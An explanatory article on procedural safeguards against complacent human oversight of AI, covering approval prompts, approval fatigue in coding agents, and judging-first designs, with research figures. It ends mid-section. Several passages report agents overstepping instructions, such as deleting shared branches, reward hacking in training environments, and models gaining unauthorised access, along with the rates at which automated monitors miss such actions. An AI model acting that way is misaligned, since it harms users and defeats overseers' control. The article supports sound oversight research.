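# Procedural safeguards against complacency in AI oversight: checkpoints, delays, challengers, rotation and two-person authorisation

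## Why people stop checking AI systems, and how over-reliance is measured

People who supervise a mostly reliable automated system, such as an AI model that drafts decisions for a human to approve, tend to check it less over time and to approve its mistakes along with its good work. Procedural safeguards against complacency are working rules that organisations adopt to prevent this. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine, finance and security, which had the problem long before language models existed.

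There are six main safeguards. A checkpoint stops work until a person has reviewed and approved it. An enforced wait sets a minimum time before a reviewer may see the AI's advice or approve it. Delayed execution leaves time after approval for someone to cancel the decision before it takes effect. A challenger is a person, team or system assigned to argue against a proposed decision or look for faults in it. Rotation is a planned change in who reviews, what they review, or whether they work with the AI at all. Two-person authorisation lets an action take effect only after two authorised people approve it.

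Procedural safeguards all specify who must do what, when and with whom. With a technical control, engineers instead change the system itself, by making the model more accurate, displaying its uncertainty, or adding an automated monitor that blocks dangerous commands. The two overlap a little, because software often enforces a procedure, as when a greyed-out button enforces a wait. Still, a procedural safeguard works only through what a person then does, so it depends on the same attention whose lapses it is meant to compensate for.

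*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces over-reliance to the user, the technical design and the organisation's policies and training. Its Tesla case study shows how little a technical fix may achieve alone. The US road-safety regulator had found that the design of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did not keep drivers engaged. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall of two million cars, which in practice was a software update that made alerts more prominent and meant inattentive drivers could be suspended from the feature. Drivers received no training and could easily ignore the written summary, and in April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation. The brief does not present organisational rules as a cure either, and concludes that a human in the loop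 cannot prevent all errors.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has performed correctly for some time. Someone who glances at one in fifty of a spelling checker's corrections is not complacent, but a pharmacist who checks computed drug doses at the same rate probably is.

Automation bias is using a system's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the software marks healthy tissue and the radiologist orders a biopsy even though the image shows nothing unusual.

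A busy reviewer can learn from experience to check less. Suppose an AI system is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes five minutes. A reviewer who checks everything then spends more than eight hours on checks for every mistake she finds. Skipping a check saves her five minutes immediately, and 99 times in 100 nothing bad follows. When the system is wrong, the harm often appears later and somewhere else, so she may never hear of it. She therefore sees many checks that find nothing and hardly any skipped checks that cause her trouble.

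Some reduction in checking is reasonable, because a reliable source needs less scrutiny than an unreliable one and nobody can check everything. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it feels. A system that errs once in a hundred outputs has about a 60 percent chance of producing fifty correct ones in a row, and a reviewer who has just seen such a run still knows little about whether the fifty-first will be correct. Kahn and her co-authors quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had tested Autopilot in 2016: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls.

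That detail about emails fits the main review of the older research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias also occurs in both groups, that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

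If neither expertise nor a reminder to be careful solves the problem, the obvious next step is to change the working rules. The finding about teams gives reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer will be enough. Still, a measure that does not prevent automation bias may reduce it. In a late-1990s experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka, a second crew member made no difference, but explaining commission and omission errors to participants reduced the number of commission errors, though not omission errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, all of which organisations can change.

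*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced readers were still wrong more often than right on those images. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it is unclear how much those suggestions contributed to the effect. The 30 percent error rate in the later suggestions was also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept.

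### The same task with and without an aid

A comparison group without the aid is needed to tell whether people in such studies were just inattentive and would have missed the same things anyway. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center from the late 1990s, made this comparison with 80 students and a simulated flight.

Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft symbol passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid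 failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. The aided group also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although a glance at a gauge would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

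Yet in Skitka's averages, the aided students performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided group scored 83.03 and the unaided group 71.85, a difference of about eleven. On the twelve events where the aid failed, the aided group gave 5.64 correct responses and the unaided group 11.83 (both calculated by subtraction), or about six fewer with the aid. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates probably would not hold exactly, since people adjust to a less reliable machine, and the calculation treats every error as equally serious. Still, it shows why removing the aid is usually the wrong response to automation bias.

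The students underrated the aid. It gave notice of 94 percent of events, and they guessed about 81 percent. Over-reliance of this kind therefore does not require an inflated opinion of the machine, and correcting people's opinion may not remove it. Errors were more closely related to a sense that the aid had taken over the job. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Skitka's table also indicates that students who expected the aid to fail more often made fewer errors, although the accompanying text reports that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest.

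The experiment differed in most respects from AI oversight in a workplace. The participants were undergraduates who worked for course credit and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals who must answer for their decisions might be more careful. But the evidence against the aid was on the same screen, took a second to read and was always right. Someone reviewing AI-written code or a long legal summary has to work much harder to find an error, and may have no fully reliable source to check against.

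### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, measured as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, measured as the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. Both terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is a state of mind, and that someone short of time may rely on a system they distrust.

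*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found no settled way of measuring it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows whether people agreed with the AI only when it was right. A reviewer who agrees with everything scores well on both if the system is accurate. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. This gap matters for judging safeguards, because almost any rule that makes people warier will reduce over-reliance. Under-reliance also causes harm, as in a case Kahn and her co-authors include from the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, which involved a bias against the automation.

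This example shows the problem with reporting only how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations, or only how often they reject right ones. An AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones and rejects 30 of the right ones. The organisation then introduces a new rule, such as requiring a written justification for every approval. The reviewer now catches 30 of the wrong recommendations and rejects 150 of the right ones.

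| | No review, everything accepted | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Total errors | 50 | 60 | 170 |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 3.2% | 15.8% |

Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but total errors have nearly tripled. A study that reported only the fall in over-reliance would make the rule look like a success. The first column shows that, on a simple count, the reviewer was doing harm even before the rule came in.

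Counting errors is the right measure only if both kinds do equal harm, and they seldom do. Let *A* be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and *R* the harm from rejecting a right one. The total harm is 30*A* + 30*R* before the rule and 20*A* + 150*R* after it. The rule saves 10*A* and adds 120*R*, so it is worthwhile when *A* is more than twelve times *R*, leaving aside the reviewer's extra time. If a wrongful rejection wastes £20 of somebody's time, an accepted mistake must cost more than £240 to justify the rule. The rule is therefore worthwhile for preventing a £50,000 payment to a fraudster, but not for preventing a clumsy reply to a customer. By the same method, having the original reviewer at all is worthwhile once *A* exceeds one and a half times *R*. If a rejection only delays a case while a colleague takes a second look, *R* is small and strict rules do little harm, but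 if it leaves a patient without a drug, *R* may be as large as *A*.

The table also mixes two possible changes in the reviewer, a greater readiness to reject recommendations and a change in her ability to tell wrong ones from right ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, can separate them. On its usual assumption of two bell curves of equal spread, a reviewer whose discernment stayed the same would have rejected about 84 right recommendations to catch 30 wrong ones. This reviewer rejected 150 right ones. The rule made her more suspicious and also somewhat worse at judging, as might happen if the paperwork left less time for reading the case.

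Over-reliance is harder to measure in live work, where nobody knows which 50 recommendations are wrong. An organisation can estimate the number of errors from later audits, or it can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review stream and count how many the reviewers catch. Small samples are also a problem, because with 50 wrong outputs in each period, a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 40 percent is only just distinguishable from chance.

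A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have given the same answer alone. To measure the AI's influence, researchers in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's advice. They can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice. These counts measure the AI's influence better than the share of wrong outputs accepted, but that share is often more useful for oversight because a wrong approval does the same damage whether or not the AI caused it.

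All these measures assume that an output is either right or wrong. A language model's output may be correct in most paragraphs and wrong in one, or may concern a matter of judgement with no agreed answer. Raees and Papangelis describe metrics for such output as highly underexplored.

### Over-reliance on current AI systems

Most of the evidence so far concerns warning aids and simulated advice. Over-reliance might be lower with chatbots, because users have heard a great deal about their mistakes. It might also be higher, because those mistakes come in fluent, confident prose, which Ibrahim and colleagues see as a reason people fail to notice them.

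Experiments from 2026 suggest that over-reliance is still a large problem. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning and knowledge questions and let them consult a chatbot if they wished. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports that the 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. In the terms above, under-reliance was about 7 percent and over-reliance about 80 percent, so participants were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. At these rates, reviewers of the 1,000 recommendations in the example would pass 40 of the 50 wrong ones and reject about 69 of the right ones. The figures cover only trials in which people chose to use the chatbot, which may have been the questions they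 felt least sure about.

A second set of experiments tested whether people admit when they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a preprint, found that people with access to wrong AI advice were less accurate and more confident than people without it. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could decline to answer. Those working alone were right 27.5 percent of the time and those with the AI 9.2 percent. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 percent of the questions and people with it declined 6 percent.

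The researchers picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so the results don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They also can't measure under-reliance, because participants were offered almost no correct advice. Answering film trivia is also very different from approving a loan. Two of the results are still directly relevant to oversight. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more cautious but didn't remove the effect. The effect also remained when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, which is how a reviewer normally sees a recommendation awaiting approval. When such a reviewer answers "I don't know", the case goes to somebody better placed to judge it.

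## Mandatory checkpoints and approval prompts

A company that lets an AI prepare its payments might require a clerk to approve every transfer above £10,000. The designer of such a checkpoint must decide what triggers it, what the reviewer sees and must record, who may refuse approval, and what happens if nobody answers.

### How a checkpoint works

Approval prompts usually appear when an action is irreversible, broad in scope, or involves money or access. The best-documented examples come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, the prompts mainly concern access. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, and it must request approval for anything else, such as a network connection. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the principle that low-risk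 everyday actions should run freely and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, also treats actions differently depending on how easily they can be undone. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can search and read files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder because version control keeps the earlier text. An automated check reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows why scope matters. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

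How often a checkpoint interrupts reviewers depends largely on what triggers it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions, found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A checkpoint for those alone would stop work about once in 125 actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720, or about one in 14, went beyond the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. The two samples come from different products, so the comparison is rough.

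Approval prompts often show the reviewer a line of code from which she can learn little about the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those cases, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reviewer could better judge a request if the prompt listed the files that would be deleted.

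A checkpoint may also require the reviewer to record her decision, her reasons and the evidence she looked at, so that others can audit approvals later. This seems to be rare with coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 percent reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

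If nobody answers an approval prompt, the work should stay stopped. A prompt that treats silence as consent only delays the action and is not a checkpoint. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user for a decision after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and if the agent is running unattended, the process ends. The drawback of staying stopped is that an agent that reaches a checkpoint at midnight does nothing until morning, which gives users a reason to switch the checkpoint off.

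### Prompts that people can dismiss and stops that they cannot

Many approval steps are only prompts, which a person can clear with one click. A hard stop blocks the action until someone meets a further condition, such as getting a pharmacist's agreement. An on-screen reminder, like "Verify" in Skitka's crew experiment, is weaker than either because work continues whether or not anyone verifies.

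Even a prompt that people can dismiss does some good if it interrupts them. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent simulated phishing emails to 60 participants and recorded how they responded to browser warnings about the fake websites. Of those who saw a warning that interrupted them and required a choice, 79 percent heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning that left the page usable.

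But requiring a response to an alert doesn't always change what people do. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran two randomised trials of alerts for clinicians who were prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a drug that raises the risk of bleeding. In the first, which covered anti-inflammatory painkillers, 1,963 clinicians received either an alert that required a response or a standard passive alert. They dropped the order after 25 percent of the alerts that required a response and 28 percent of the passive ones, so requiring a response made no detectable difference.

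The second trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), tested a much stronger measure on 1,981 clinicians. The alert blocked orders that would combine warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with only narrow ways around it. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2 percent of cases (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent (20 of 148) under usual practice. The trial ended early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

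At the control group's rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert stopped about 85 more, or about 21 for each known delay. Whether the alert did more good than harm depends on how often the combination would have caused serious bleeding and how much harm the delays did, and the trial was designed to measure orders, not bleeds. Anyone who makes an AI checkpoint hard to pass has to weigh the same kinds of harm, though a wrong refusal may do less damage there. A patient who needs warfarin may have no good substitute, but a coding agent can often do its task another way. When OpenAI's automated reviewer refuses a request, Codex is instructed to "find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user", and Trębacz and colleagues report that it finds an acceptable solution without help in more than half of cases.

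### Approval fatigue in AI coding agents

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to each approval request as requests accumulate, and coding agents can produce many of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Many of those actions need no approval, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts.

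Users accept 93 percent of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode, and 97 percent, according to the August 2026 article. Anthropic says this suggests that many people click reflexively.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of complacency. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99 percent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97 percent, and will usually miss all ten dangerous ones. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get bored, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, yet it refused 90.3 percent of the artificial examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The approval rate depends mostly on how many requests are harmless. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could therefore mean that users had become less attentive,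 that the agent had become better behaved, or that the mix of users had changed.

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to say no. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, although users probably rejected many of the plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw danger.

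The best way to test approval prompts is to seed an error, as Anthropic did in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 percent), an over-reliance rate of about 86 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

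Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. The decline over the session is less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a change to its product. Still, even a catch rate well above the one in seven measured would not make manual approval look like a dependable control.

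In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is the work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

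That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Someone who corrects an agent's approach is clearly paying attention, but a destructive command may finish before she has read it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Supervision also seems to decrease as work gets harder. On Anthropic's public programming interface, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

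When prompts become too frequent, people get rid of them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". Of the 105 file-handling reports in which user review played a part, 80 involved automatic approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the whole system less safe. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that did so could keep approving actions that a user had accepted only because she was tired.

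Both companies have responded by having a second AI system decide most approvals and asking a person only about the rest. In OpenAI's snapshot, this cut the requests that would have interrupted the user from 720 to three. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only six that it let through. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still misses 11 percent. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions during real work. The company conceded that for someone who checks every action carefully, the automated check is arguably a step backwards. It still recommends that people review changes to critical infrastructure themselves.

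### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security researchers had studied a similar problem for years before coding agents arrived. People become habituated to warnings, responding less with each repetition. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. Warnings that changed their appearance each time held attention better.

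The effect also appears outside the scanner. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings varied in appearance. In a companion experiment over a working week, attention partly recovered between days.

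Changing how a prompt looks does not direct the reviewer to what needs examining. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013) tested designs that drew people's attention to the important text, some of which temporarily blocked clicking. In one experiment, participants repeatedly saw the same dialog box with a field whose contents did not matter, until critical information appeared in that field. Participants whose dialog had delayed them were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who had an ordinary dialog.

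This resembles Anthropic's planted-command test because both put something important in a familiar box. But the dialog box text, like the gauges in Skitka's experiment, took only a moment to read, and paying more attention helps only if reviewers can understand what they are looking at.

### Why some checkpoints become a formality

The best-known checkpoint outside computing is the surgical safety checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team paused before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent among 3,733 patients before the change to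 0.8 percent among 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found little change in deaths or complications. It covered more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain, and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the earlier halving of deaths.

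Neither study had a control group, so some of the improvement in the eight hospitals may have had other causes, and several of them had more room to improve than hospitals in Ontario. The two groups also adopted the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had local leaders who introduced it to their teams and researchers who recorded whether staff carried out the safety steps. Even there, the share of operations in which the team completed all six measured steps rose only from 34 to 57 percent. Ontario's government made hospitals report their compliance publicly, and they reported very high compliance, but a ticked box does not show that staff did the check. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for its result was that staff had not really used the checklist.

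AI developers have had a related problem with their own checkpoints. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement-learning environments, practice tasks that reward success, and some have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze changes for about a month from April, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them.

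Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. On 31 August 2026 it said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It did not publish the new criteria or say how many flags had been wrongly dismissed, so outsiders cannot tell how common these dismissals were or whether the change has worked. The company suspects that such flaws may have contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

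Those reviewers trusted the automated monitor too little, so their error was under-reliance rather than automation bias, but the practical result was the same as approving bad work. A stricter rule can help by requiring reviewers to show that an environment is sound before they dismiss a flag. If many flags are false, though, the rule will also delay good environments, much as the warfarin alert delayed treatment. Anthropic says it also expects to make its monitors more precise.

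Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people check more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some of its actions without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a gap too small to count as a difference.

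Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what the agent has changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without a close look. These are self-reports from volunteers, and careful people may be more likely to read diffs. But the finding fits the experiments with dialog boxes, in which people made better decisions when the design drew their attention to the important part.

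Letting users write their own rules in advance is a less promising remedy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review, while 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

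Most of the checkpoints that changed behaviour did more than ask for approval. The warfarin alert made the risky order difficult to complete, and the surgical checklist gave the team specific facts to confirm aloud. Seeded errors can show whether a checkpoint still works, but a completion rate can't, because it can be 100 percent whether people review carefully or not at all.

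## Judging first and enforced waits before approval

A checkpoint gives a reviewer the chance to think about a decision, but if she sees the AI's answer first, she may only look for reasons to agree with it. An organisation can make her record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. It can also make her wait before she sees or approves the advice. Medicine has long used similar measures, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt habitual judgement. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

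### How the rules are meant to work

Judging first is a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models anchoring mathematically in a reviewer choosing between two answers. She multiplies three ratios: how strongly the evidence in the case favours one answer over the other, how strongly the AI's output favours it, and how much likelier that answer seemed beforehand. Each ratio has an exponent, which is 1 for a perfectly rational reviewer. An anchored reviewer gives the AI's output an exponent greater than 1.

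Suppose the documents in a loan file favour refusal by 4 to 1. The AI recommends approval, and its record makes that advice worth 3 to 1 for approval. A rational reviewer with no prior view refuses the loan, because 4 outweighs 3. If her exponent for the AI is 2, she squares the 3, counts the advice as 9 to 1, and approves.

A reviewer who judges before seeing the AI's advice cannot give that advice too much weight in her first judgement, and she can then compare it with her own answer. But she may become attached to her answer. In the same model, giving too much weight to a prior view is confirmation bias, which would lead her to reject good advice.

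An enforced wait before the advice appears gives the reviewer time to form her own view, while a wait afterwards gives her time to adjust her answer away from it. People tend to stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer, because further thought takes effort, so Rastogi and her colleagues expected more time to reduce anchoring on the advice.

A reviewer can easily satisfy both rules without thinking. She can read her email during an enforced wait, and she can give a token answer when asked to judge first. If 95 percent of cases deserve approval, she can enter "approve" every time without reading anything and still be right 95 percent of the time. Seeding the cases with deliberate errors would reveal this, because she would approve those too.

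Judging first also requires a task that the reviewer can do herself. A clerk can decide whether an invoice is valid before seeing the AI's opinion, but a programmer can't write a 400-line program each time she has to review one. She could still list beforehand which files the change should affect, and then check whether it affects any others.

### The carbohydrate experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice, analysed answers from 199 online workers. Each question showed a picture of a meal, and participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source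 of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

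They compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion immediately and explained how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of the two also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI. Each participant tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of each twelve.

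These are the results for the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrates:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who used it still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which required both ingredients to be right, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could have been chance. The share of fully correct answers on the questions the AI got wrong rose from 3 to 9 percent.

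Overall accuracy barely changed, so losses when the AI was right must have offset most of the gains when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that, when the AI was right, participants picked the correct ingredient about 72 percent of the time with ordinary advice and about 67 percent with forcing. This AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong in 5 percent of cases, forcing would correct about one decision in 100 and spoil about five. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a mistake did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a good suggestion. The five-point loss is uncertain because it comes from rounded figures, but a rule that helps with a poor AI may not be worthwhile with a good one.

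Buçinca and her colleagues report that people did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and preferred least and found most difficult. The evidence for this trade-off is correlational. Average ratings of trust and preference were slightly but not significantly lower for the forcing designs, although participants did find those designs more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether an organisation should choose a first judgement or a 30-second wait.

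The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. In the upper half, forcing reduced acceptance of the wrong carbohydrate source from 77 to 57 percent. In the lower half, acceptance fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not significant. The difference between the halves was smaller for correct answers when the AI was wrong, which rose significantly in both, by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower. On the full decision, only the upper half clearly improved.

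The upper half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary advice, while the lower half rated the two about equally. The people most likely to benefit from the rule may therefore be the ones who complain about it.

### What people do with more time

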